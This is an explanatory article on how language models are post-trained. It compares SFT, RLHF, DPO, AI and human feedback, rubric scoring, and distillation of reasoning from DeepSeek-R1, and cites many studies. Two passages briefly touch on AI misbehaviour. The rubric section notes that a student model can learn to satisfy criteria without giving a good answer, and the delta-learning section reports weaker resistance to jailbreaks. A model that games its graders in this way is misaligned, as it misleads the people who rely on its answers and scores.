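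### Judging is often easier than writing

*Llama 2* argued that people can judge work they could not produce. The same may be true of models, which could solve a puzzle about RLHF that Swamy and colleagues described.

DPO trains the language model directly on preference data, while standard RLHF first trains a separate reward model on that data and then uses it to train the language model. The reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the data it learned from, and the language model's own answers add no new human judgments. Swamy and colleagues proved that both methods produce the same model under ideal conditions, including perfect optimization and reward models that can express exactly the same preferences as the language models. In practice, methods that use a reward model to score fresh answers usually do better.

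Swamy and colleagues reproduced the gap with Pythia models trained to summarize Reddit posts. Both versions started from the same SFT model and learned from the same preference data with the same algorithm, DPO. One version trained on the stored preference pairs. The other wrote 25 summaries of each post, which a reward model ranked, and trained on the best and the worst. GPT-4o preferred the second version's summaries, and its win rate stayed 10 to 12 points higher when they reduced the amount of preference data.

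Swamy and colleagues then tested other explanations. Neither extra training nor a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model could account for the gap, because both versions took the same number of steps and used the same penalty. Nearly tripling the number of training examples barely changed the result, so fresh answers don't seem to be valuable in themselves. The benefit also didn't depend on training the reward model on answers from many different models. They accept that some of these factors may still contribute.

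One proposed explanation is that a good judge is often simpler than a good writer and therefore takes less data to learn. In a maze, for example, checking a path only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. A limited set of human comparisons may be enough to train a good judge but not a good writer. Reinforcement learning then searches for behavior that the judge rates highly, which takes computation but no more human data. A model trained directly on the comparisons has to learn to write well from them alone.

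Two findings fit this account. A reward model that gave each summary a single score predicted people's choices better than one that computed the score from token probabilities, as DPO does. Reward models much smaller than the language model also chose between its summaries almost as well as reward models of the same size as the language model, which suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

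The account also predicts that the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways:

- They limited the summaries to two words, so that writing one was about as simple as judging it. Using a reward model on fresh answers then improved the win rate by only about one point.
- They scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap with a human-written reference. A judge of this kind has to know the reference for each post, and anyone who knows the reference can write the ideal summary by copying it. The advantage vanished.

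The ROUGE-L result is the stronger evidence because that test did not shorten the summaries. Two-word summaries leave almost no room for compounding errors, so the result from them fits either explanation.

These experiments used one task, one family of small models and mostly AI judges. They compared two ways of learning from preferences rather than RLHF with SFT on example answers, although Swamy and colleagues expect the same reasoning to apply there. The advantage should disappear with unlimited preference data, because the data would then show the model what to write in every situation. Swamy and colleagues expect a larger advantage on tasks that require long-range planning, which they did not test.

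### Wrong answers and the two directions of KL divergence

SFT only gives a model answers to copy. Goldberg argued that this is a weaker form of teaching, because a careless teacher can leave out the cases that matter. If every example of addition looks like 12 + 34 = 46, a learner could conclude that digits are never carried between columns, and more examples of the same kind won't correct this. A learner that tries 17 + 25, answers 32 and is told that this is wrong has a reason to change the rule.

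RLHF and DPO single out the mistakes that the model is most likely to make, at least when the model's own poor answers appear in the training data. SFT doesn't target those mistakes, although raising the probability of a good answer lowers the total probability of all the others, since the probabilities must sum to one.

Another difference concerns how each method measures the distance between the model and its target. The KL divergence gives different results depending on which model writes the answers:

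$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\Big[\log\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}\Big], \qquad \text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}\Big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $p$ is its target. The forward KL averages over answers sampled from $p$, and the reverse KL averages over answers sampled from $\pi$. Minimizing the SFT loss is the same as minimizing the forward KL, because the two differ only by an amount that doesn't depend on $\pi$.

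RLHF minimizes the reverse KL. To see this, take the exact solution $\pi^*$ from the derivation of DPO and substitute it into the RLHF objective for a single prompt:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Training can't change $Z(x)$, so it can only raise the left-hand side by bringing the model closer to $\pi^*$ in the reverse direction.

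The direction of the divergence matters only when a model can't match its target perfectly, since a perfect match has zero divergence in either direction. For example, a teacher might have two equally good answers to a prompt and very rarely mix them together. A small student can't reliably keep the two apart, so it has to either cover both, sometimes mixing them, or settle on one.

| | First good answer | Second good answer | Muddled mixture | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
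|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | | |
| Student that covers both | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| Student that settles on one | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

SFT would favor the first student, even though 40% of its answers are muddled, because forward KL heavily penalizes a model for leaving out something the teacher often writes. Reverse KL favors the second student because it penalizes a model for writing things the teacher rarely would. Most users would also prefer the second student, although it almost always gives the same answer.

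This may help explain why copying a much stronger model works poorly. The example favors feedback, however, because it assumes that both methods train the student to match the teacher. In RLHF the target depends on the reward model, and if the reward model overrates an answer, the reverse KL will concentrate the student's probability on that answer just as strongly. On-policy distillation avoids this problem by using the reverse KL with the teacher's own probabilities instead of a reward model.

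The forward KL also has an advantage, because reverse-KL methods learn from what the student writes and so can't strengthen an answer it never produces. Thinking Machines notes that SFT can make such answers possible, after which reverse-KL methods can choose among them. Similarly, Yue and colleagues found that copying a stronger model's reasoning added abilities that reinforcement learning did not. This is a good reason to train on examples first.

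### Unfamiliar inputs and variety

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared the methods on inputs unlike those in training. All the main models started from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. In one task, the models learned to summarize Reddit posts and were then tested on news articles. In the other, they learned to follow instructions generated by a language model and were then tested on AlpacaEval and on a harder set in which each prompt required several steps. GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference.

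RLHF beat SFT on every test set, familiar or not. It is less clear whether RLHF also adapted better to unfamiliar data, because it already scored higher on familiar data. Both models' scores against the references dropped by about the same amount on news articles and AlpacaEval, but the RLHF model's score dropped much less on prompts with several steps. In direct comparisons, the RLHF model's win rate against the SFT model was also about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on familiar instructions.

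Kirk and colleagues also had the SFT model write 16 answers and used the reward model to pick the best. This beat RLHF on summaries but lost to it on following instructions. The method leaves the underlying model unchanged, so it shows that a good reward model can provide much of the benefit without any reinforcement learning, though it takes more compute each time someone uses the model. When the task changed from summarizing Reddit posts to summarizing news articles, the reward model's agreement with people's choices fell only from 75.8% to 71.6%, and people also agree with one another less about news summaries.

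The RLHF model's summaries were less varied than the SFT model's. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and found that the RLHF summaries of a given post were much more alike, in both wording and meaning. A third measure, based on logical contradictions between summaries, showed no real difference. Summaries of different posts were also somewhat more alike after RLHF, which suggests that the model had developed a habitual style.

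This is roughly what we would expect from the reverse KL, but some details are harder to explain. The penalty for drifting from the SFT model should preserve some of its variety, yet when Kirk and colleagues strengthened the penalty, both variety and performance fell. Using the reward model to pick the best of 16 SFT outputs did not reduce variety between posts on the measures of wording and meaning, so the reward model can't be the only cause. They found no clear loss of variety on the instruction task, possibly because their measures suit short texts.

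Less variety matters little to a user who wants one good answer. It is a greater drawback in writing fiction, searching for a model's weaknesses, or any task where software generates many answers and picks one.

### A card game with changed rules

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) drew a sharper contrast in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks whose results a program could check. In one, a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. With 5, 4, 10 and 7, one solution is $(7-5)\times 10 + 4$. In the other, it had to follow directions through real city streets.

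The researchers gave the model some supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal amounts of computation. They then tested it on changed versions of the tasks. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In navigation, the model had learned to answer with compass points and now had to use terms such as "left" and "slightly right". Other tests kept the rules but changed the cards' color or used a different city.

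| Test | After initial SFT | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards shown as images, new values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation in text, new direction terms | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with images, new direction terms | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards shown as images, other color | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
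| Navigation with images, other cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The figures for new direction terms are the share of individual steps that were correct, and the others are the share of tasks completed. More SFT made the model worse in all six tests, and reinforcement learning made it better. With images, reinforcement learning also made the model better at recognizing the cards, while more SFT made it worse.

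The paper's title overstates the result a little. Under the new card values, the model trained with reinforcement learning still failed about 85% of the time, and most of its lead came from the SFT model's decline. The SFT model's fall from 80.8% to 1.3% in navigation is a serious but quite specific failure to generalize, since the model probably kept answering with compass points whatever the instructions said.

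During reinforcement learning, the model could also make several attempts, and the program reported what was wrong after each one. When Chu and colleagues allowed ten attempts, training raised the success rate under the new card values by 6.0 points, compared with 0.5 points when they allowed only one. Learning to respond to corrections therefore seems to account for a large part of the gain.

SFT was necessary at the start. Without it, the base model wrote rambling answers that the program couldn't score, and every attempt at reinforcement learning failed. But too much SFT was harmful, because reinforcement learning could not restore a model's ability to handle new rules once the model had overfitted to the old ones. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that other base models may not need SFT first. Since a program supplied all the rewards, the experiment is evidence about reinforcement learning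 but not about human preferences.

### Better examples for supervised fine-tuning

Later papers trace much of this difference to the training data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes it to "frozen prompts", where every SFT example has the same instructions. A model trained this way can learn to ignore the instructions, since they never change. When the examples included varied prompts, SFT models learned to follow new instructions. Adding step-by-step reasoning to the answers helped them with harder versions of the tasks. With both changes, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on the paper's decision-making tests.

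*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) looks at how many answers each method gets to learn from. In its experiments, reinforcement learning generated eight answers to each prompt, but the usual SFT dataset contained one correct answer. The paper compares three ways of making the contest fairer:

- Giving SFT as many correct answers to each prompt as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000 in all, brought its general reasoning performance to just below that of the model trained with reinforcement learning.
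- Adding about 98,000 incorrect answers, to match the total number that reinforcement learning had generated, made the two methods comparable.
- Using a carefully chosen mixture of sources as well made SFT better than reinforcement learning. The mixture also did much better than answers from a larger model alone.

It is surprising that incorrect answers help, because SFT trains the model to copy them. A solution with the wrong final answer may still contain useful reasoning. This complicates the argument about negative feedback, since a model can evidently learn something useful from a wrong answer without being told that it is wrong.

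These results undermine the idea that SFT can only memorize, but the methods still differ in practice. Reinforcement learning generates varied answers as it runs, whereas SFT needs someone to assemble them, and selecting only correct answers requires the same kind of checker that reinforcement learning uses. The results also come from problems with checkable answers, so they don't show that more example answers would let SFT match RLHF on open-ended requests, where people's preferences are harder to specify.

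### Forgetting

A model can also lose existing abilities as it learns new ones. In *RL's Razor*, Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal (2025) argue that online reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on answers it has just written, causes less forgetting than SFT. This is probably because the training examples are close to what the model would already write. De la Fuente and Conmy found that imitation data also did less damage when it was close to what the student would write.

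Thinking Machines found something similar when it trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents. The training weakened the model's ability to follow instructions, so Thinking Machines added chat examples to the training data to limit the damage. Examples written by Qwen3-8B itself preserved its chat abilities better than examples written by Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family.

Abilities gained through reinforcement learning may be easy to lose. Thinking Machines cites evidence that reinforcement learning changes only small parts of a network, and suggests that later training on a lot of new data can therefore disrupt what the model learned. A developer who adds new knowledge to a finished assistant may have to repeat some of its post-training.

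## Can a stronger model's judgments replace human feedback?

A strong model's judgments can replace most human comparisons in training a chat assistant, at a small fraction of the cost. But some of the improvement that developers credited to this feedback in 2023 came from using a better model to judge answers than to write the examples the assistant was trained to imitate. People still write the principles that guide many of these judgments, and human judgments seem most useful in difficult cases.

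### Constitutional AI

In AI feedback, a judge model ranks or scores answers, and a student model trains on those judgments much as it would on human ones. This method falls between human feedback and imitation, because the student learns which answers the judge rates higher without having to copy the judge's own writing.

The earliest documented large-scale use of AI feedback was constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. People wrote a "constitution", a list of principles about matters such as whether an answer is truthful or encourages violence. After that, the method had two stages, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 7*.

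The first stage produced examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, then criticized each answer using a principle from the list and rewrote it. It repeated the criticism and rewriting with further principles, and the last version became the example answer.

In the second stage, a feedback model received a prompt, some of the principles and two answers labeled A and B. Its preferred answer was the one whose letter it gave the higher probability. Anthropic trained a reward model on these preferences and then used reinforcement learning as in ordinary RLHF.

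In Constitutional AI, Anthropic used a model's feedback only for harmlessness and still relied on human comparisons for helpfulness. The change was also smaller than it sounds, since OpenAI's contractors had already been applying written instructions, and Anthropic gave that job to a model.

### Human and AI labels compared

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared AI and human feedback on summarization, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. Models trained on AI labels performed about as well as models trained on human labels on all three tasks.

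They also tried a judge no larger than the student, and one identical to the student's starting version. Training on the identical model's judgments could still beat the SFT baseline. No stronger model was involved, so the student can't have improved by absorbing a teacher's abilities. The result fits the idea that judging an answer is easier than writing one.

In another variant, Lee and colleagues dropped the reward model and had an off-the-shelf language model score each answer during reinforcement learning. This did better than the usual method. A reward model grows less reliable as the model being trained changes. Direct scoring avoids this problem but requires running a large model on every answer.

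People and models can make different choices even when the results are similar on average, and neither judges very consistently. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that when annotators rated two answers separately and also ranked them against each other, the ratings and the ranking disagreed in 60% of comparisons, for both human and AI annotators.

### Zephyr and UltraFeedback

AI feedback became available to developers of open models in 2023 through a dataset called UltraFeedback. It contains answers from 17 models, ranging from Alpaca-7B to GPT-4, along with GPT-4's scores for those answers. Developers could then pair the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with a lower-scoring one and train on the pairs with DPO.

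Hugging Face used GPT-4's preferences instead of human feedback to train Zephyr, a chat model built on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. It first trained the model on UltraChat, a set of conversations written by GPT-3.5, and then applied DPO to the UltraFeedback pairs. Zephyr scored higher on MT-Bench than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, for which Meta had collected more than a million human comparisons. However, the two had different base models, and GPT-4 both supplied Zephyr's training preferences and graded the test.

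Zephyr's examples came from a weaker model than GPT-4, which supplied its judgments, so the improvement may have come from GPT-4's greater ability rather than from preference training itself.

### Using the judge as a teacher

Sharma and colleagues tested this by having the same strong model either write answers or judge them. They took about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT and trained several base models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi, in three ways:

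- SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts.
- SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on the other 90% with GPT-4 choosing the better answer in each pair.
- SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

Using only 10% of the prompts for SFT put the feedback method at little disadvantage, because SFT on all of them was barely better. Each preference pair contained one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from the student, which worked better than two from the student. GPT-4 then judged the finished models on AlpacaEval's instructions by comparing their answers with those of text-davinci-003.

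For most base models, adding GPT-4's feedback after SFT on GPT-3.5's answers raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points. But training only on GPT-4's answers did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 both wrote the initial examples and judged the pairs of answers, the feedback stage added little or nothing. The results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4.

An additional experiment with Mistral 7B used PPO instead of DPO. Starting from the model trained on GPT-3.5's answers, DPO raised the win rate by 14.4 points and PPO by at most 3.4. That left PPO roughly 20 points below SFT on GPT-4's answers. Sharma and colleagues had little computing power for PPO and trained only a small set of added parameters, so the result is weak evidence of how well PPO can work.

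The researchers found that feedback helped substantially only when the judge was clearly better than the model that wrote the examples and the base model was strong enough to benefit. Llama 7B gained little from GPT-4's feedback. To test whether Llama's own poor answers were the cause, the researchers swapped the preference data of two models.

| Base model | Win rate with preferences over Llama 7B's answers | Win rate with preferences over Mistral 7B's answers |
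|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

The swap changed each win rate by less than 3 points, while the choice of base model changed it by more than 20. Llama 7B's weakness therefore came mostly from the model itself.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that feedback worked less well because the students' answers were much worse than GPT-4's. If the starting model writes an excellent answer once in a billion attempts, the 22,000-fold increase in odds from the earlier DPO example raises that only to about once in 45,000. The model would learn to write such answers much faster by copying a teacher that often writes them.

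The choice of judge may have biased the results in either direction. Sharma and colleagues expected it to favor feedback, because GPT-4's judgments were used both to train the model and to measure success. But Lambert cites evidence that models rate their own writing more highly, which would favor a model trained to imitate GPT-4. The experiment also used only single-turn prompts and short answers, and did not separately test knowledge or reasoning.

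They warned against applying their conclusion to human feedback, because people find it easier to compare answers than to write good ones. A model, however, may need more computation to compare two answers than to write one, because it has to process both.

### Learning from pairs of weak answers

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model with no stronger model to copy could learn from answers no better than its own. They started from the 8-billion-parameter SFT version of Tülu 3, collected answers from two smaller Llama models, and then measured the Tülu model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

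| Further training | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 76.0% |
| SFT on answers from the 3B model, which scores 75.7% | 70.3% |
| SFT on answers from the 1B model, which scores 44.4% | 46.4% |
| DPO, preferring the 3B model's answers to the 1B model's | 81.5% |

The student fell almost to the weakest model's level when it copied that model, but rose above both smaller models when trained on the difference between them.

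Other tests showed the same pattern. Geng and colleagues removed the strongest models' answers from UltraFeedback and trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct on the rest. SFT on the preferred answers reduced its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it slightly, to 64.5. They also trained this model to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller Llama, which raised the average by 0.4 points. Reversing the preferences lowered it by 0.7, so the gain depended on which answers the model was trained to prefer.

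A simple experiment shows how preference training can push a model beyond its examples. A model that normally used about six bold headings per answer was trained on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the other had two. SFT on the three-heading answers reduced its average to 4.4, while DPO on the pairs increased it to 81, with almost every word in bold. The model had learned that more headings were better, and the pairs included no examples with too many.

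Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a much simpler model, a classifier that sorts inputs into two groups using a list of weights. The closer its weights point to the ideal direction $\theta^*$, the more accurate it is. Suppose it learns to prefer the labels of a better teacher, with weights $\theta_c$, to those of a worse one, with weights $\theta_r$. On average, training then moves its own weights in the direction

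$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}.$$

A teacher that is right 70% of the time has a cosine similarity of 0.59 with the ideal direction, and one that is right 60% of the time has 0.31. The difference between them therefore has a component of 0.28 towards the ideal. A student that is already right 80% of the time, with a similarity of 0.81, would get worse if it matched either teacher, but it can improve by moving in the direction of the difference. That difference also includes a part that comes from the teachers' mistakes, but when there are many weights, this part rarely reinforces the student's own mistakes. With more than 2,000 weights, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers would improve this student, provided that training stops at the right time.

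In their largest test, Geng and colleagues replaced all of Tülu 3's preference data. The original data used answers from a pool of 22 models, which GPT-4o judged at a cost of about $10,000. For the replacement, the researchers paired answers from Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters and always marked the larger model's answer as preferred. Training on these pairs raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. GPT-4o agreed with this rule about 80% of the time, and using its judgments of the same small-model answers gave 62.9, so a strong judge was unnecessary here.

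The method has limits. Widening the quality gap between the two answers stopped helping at about half a point on a five-point scale. Training the student to prefer the 72-billion-parameter Qwen's answers to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter version made it worse, possibly because DPO reduced the probability of both answers when both were better than the student's own. Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, fell from 90.1 to 74.7 with the best small-model data and to 79.1 with the original data. The process also still included strong supervision, because the SFT version of Tülu 3 had already learned from human and GPT-4o answers.

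### Scoring answers with rubrics

A rubric breaks a judgment into a list of criteria for a particular prompt, and a judging model checks an answer against each one. This shows what is wrong with an answer, which simply picking the better of two answers does not. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to tasks with no single correct answer.

Lambert gives the example of a museum curator who asks for five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. Some criteria for judging the answer are strict, such as including exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period, while others are looser, such as using engaging language. In one method for science questions, a language model writes 7 to 20 weighted criteria per question. Essential facts earn up to 5 points, and common mistakes lose 1 or 2. An answer that includes an essential fact worth 5 points and a complete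 explanation worth 3, but makes a mistake that subtracts 2, would score 6 out of 8.

Rubrics became popular in 2025 and have improved results in scientific reasoning and factual accuracy. They make it harder for a fluent answer to score well on style alone, but a student model can still learn to satisfy the criteria without giving a good answer. Writing criteria for each prompt is partly meant to limit this. It also changes the job of experts, who have to decide which facts an answer must contain or check the facts chosen by the model that writes the rubric.

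### Where human judges are still needed

The strongest argument for AI feedback is its price. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs $1 to $10 or more and an AI comparison less than one cent. At those prices, 100,000 comparisons would cost at least $100,000 from people and under $1,000 from a model.

Lambert describes human labels as noisy but not very biased, and AI labels as consistent but more biased. More data can reduce noise. For example, if 25 people each have a 65% chance of picking the better answer and judge independently, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. But if a model systematically prefers longer answers, training on more of its labels will only strengthen that preference in the student.

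This suggests using both human and AI feedback. Lambert cites two 2025 studies that got the best results by sending difficult comparisons to people and most of the rest to a model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes newer methods that combine many biased AI labels with a small number of good human ones. Under certain assumptions, these methods can provably recover the preferences people would have expressed. Lambert notes that no study has determined the best balance across all kinds of task, partly because academic researchers struggle to obtain good human data.

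### The human, the comparison and the reinforcement learning

Most of these gains came from DPO, which isn't reinforcement learning in the strict sense. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that PPO, which is, beat DPO by up to 2.5% in math and 1.2% in general domains, while better preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. For chat models, the quality of the comparisons seems to matter more than the algorithm that learns from them.

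Whether a model learns more from comparisons than from examples depends largely on how good it already is. The models in Sharma and colleagues' experiments were far weaker than GPT-4, so they could learn a lot from its answers. Tülu 3 had nothing to gain from copying models at or below its own level, but it could still learn from the differences between their answers.

That doesn't fully reconcile the two studies. Sharma and colleagues found that feedback added almost nothing after SFT on a strong model's answers, but Tülu 3 gained about six points from preference training after SFT on GPT-4o's answers. Tülu 3 had a newer base model and nearly six times as many prompts, and Geng and colleagues measured the gain mostly on benchmarks with fixed answers. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

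Human judgment is the easiest part to replace in routine comparisons, but none of these experiments shows what would happen without any human judgment. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with human feedback before anyone used it as a judge, so models trained on its choices still learned human preferences indirectly.

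## Can reasoning be copied, or does it need reinforcement learning?

A small model can learn much of a stronger model's reasoning by copying the stronger model's written working. In the best-documented case, a 32-billion-parameter model that copied DeepSeek-R1 solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself and 47.0% for a model of the same smaller size trained with reinforcement learning alone. But R1 had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and the models that copied it picked up less of its knowledge and chat skill than of its reasoning. A newer method, on-policy distillation, combines the two approaches.

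### Reasoning traces and verifiable rewards

A reasoning trace is the working a model writes before its final answer. It can run to thousands of tokens and often includes checks, corrections and abandoned attempts. Developers can use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train a model to write useful traces.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, applied reinforcement learning directly to its 671-billion-parameter base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, with the reasoning and the final answer in separately marked parts. A program gave equally weighted rewards for a correct result and for following this format, but did not grade the reasoning itself. In mathematics it compared the final answer with the known one, and in programming it ran the code against test cases.

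The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the other answers to the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn one point, and the rest earn nothing. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets a score of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes every token of the correct answers more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all earn the same points, so the model learns nothing from the question.

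DeepSeek measured progress on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students with 30 questions a year, each with a number as its answer. During training, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, the traces grew longer, and the model began to re-examine its own steps. In one solution, it stopped partway, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again.

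This model, R1-Zero, was a poor assistant. It sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one trace, and it won only 24.7% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, the chat benchmark. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it on several thousand conversational examples, then applied more reinforcement learning, more SFT and a final round of reinforcement learning. The final round added reward models for helpfulness and safety, with the helpfulness judgments coming from another DeepSeek model. This round raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 62.1% to 87.6% but AIME accuracy only from 78.1% to 79.8%. Examples and preferences supplied most of the chat skills in a model whose reasoning came from verifiable rewards.

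### Copying DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek then generated 800,000 samples with R1 and trained smaller open models from the Qwen and Llama families on them, using SFT but no reinforcement learning. For comparison, it gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without any copying.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
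|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 671B | SFT and reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Qwen 32B | Copying R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen 14B | Copying R1 | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen 7B | Copying R1 | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen 1.5B | Copying R1 | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen 32B | Reinforcement learning alone | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI's own, without long traces | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

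Copying did better than reinforcement learning on all three tests. On AIME, it closed 78% of the gap between the model trained with reinforcement learning alone and R1, compared with 66% in programming and 43% in science. Smaller students benefited less, with a slow decline down to 14 billion parameters and a steep one below that. Other factors also mattered, since a 70-billion-parameter Llama that copied R1 scored 70.0% on AIME, slightly less than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen.

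The comparison is uneven because the student that copied R1's traces benefited from the reinforcement learning already done on R1, a model about 20 times as large. A model of the student's size can also score higher than 72.6%. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 79.5%, from tests by Alibaba's Qwen team, for QwQ-32B, another reasoning model with 32 billion parameters.

Reinforcement learning alone is harder to use on small models. In DeepSeek's early attempts with 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models, the answers became longer and repetitive but no more accurate. Qwen2-Math-7B, a base model with more mathematical training, did better. It reached 22.3% on AIME after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for the version that Qwen had post-trained in the ordinary way.

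### Better examples and the choice of teacher

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out which examples teach reasoning best. In most, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 31,600 examples and averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, programming and science.

The choice of questions mattered most. The best source of programming questions produced an average score 17.2 points higher than the worst. The two best sources together worked better than a mix of 16 (41.3 against 36.4), so quality mattered more than variety. Using fewer questions with up to 16 answers each worked about as well as using more questions with one answer each, so it is easy to enlarge a dataset when good questions are scarce.

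Removing answers that were probably wrong did not help. Students trained on answers that a GPT model had verified averaged 61.4 on the mathematics tests, compared with 64.8 for students trained on the same number of randomly selected answers. This fits the evidence that a solution with a wrong result can still contain useful reasoning.

QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, even though R1 was the strongest model. R1 beat QwQ-32B by 8 points on the science test GPQA Diamond and by 23 on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian entrance exam. But students trained on QwQ-32B's answers to mathematics questions averaged 44.2, compared with 41.6 for students trained on R1's. With programming questions, the averages were 44.2 and 42.3. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus was a far worse teacher than either.

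One possible reason is that the student has limited capacity and training. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes experiments on distillation during pre-training in which better teachers helped up to a point and then made the student worse. More training changed which teacher was best for the student. Another possible reason is that QwQ belongs to the same family as the student, so its traces may have been closer to what the student would have written itself. De la Fuente and Conmy found that this similarity reduced the damage from copying, but Guha and colleagues did not test this explanation.

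They used QwQ to write a final dataset of 1.2 million examples, and the resulting model, OpenThinker3-7B, scored 69.0% on AIME 2024. Its average on 12 tests can be compared with two other 7-billion-parameter models:

| Model | Training | Average on 12 tests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled 7B model | Copying R1 | 42.9 |
| AceReason | The same model, plus reinforcement learning | 52.9 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | Copying QwQ-32B, with better-chosen questions | 55.3 |

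Training on better examples therefore helped slightly more than training on the older ones and then adding reinforcement learning. The comparison slightly favors OpenThinker3, because Guha and colleagues chose their methods based on results from eight of the 12 tests. But OpenThinker3 also beat AceReason on three of the four tests they had held back.

### Why copying worked better than in 2023

In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues trained LLaMA models on ChatGPT's answers, which improved the models' style but mostly not their abilities. No experiment has isolated what changed, but there are several likely causes.

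The students were much better to begin with. LLaMA 13B solved 14.5% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K before any post-training, while the *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives 85.4% for the Qwen2.5-7B base model, though the test conditions may have differed. In DeepSeek's results, the same 800,000 samples produced AIME scores from 28.9% to 72.6%, depending on the student. These results support Gudibande and colleagues' view that weak base models had held their students back.

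The examples also contained more to learn from. ChatGPT's answers mostly gave finished explanations, whereas R1's traces show how to try an approach, check it and abandon it. The traces are long, too. Even at 2,000 tokens each, 800,000 samples would total 1.6 billion tokens, more than ten times the largest dataset Gudibande and colleagues used.

A student that learns to write long traces also does more computation on each problem. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. Taking the most common of 64 separate GPT-4o answers raised its AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, so generating more tokens isn't enough by itself. The gain was probably small because GPT-4o couldn't build on or correct one answer when writing another.

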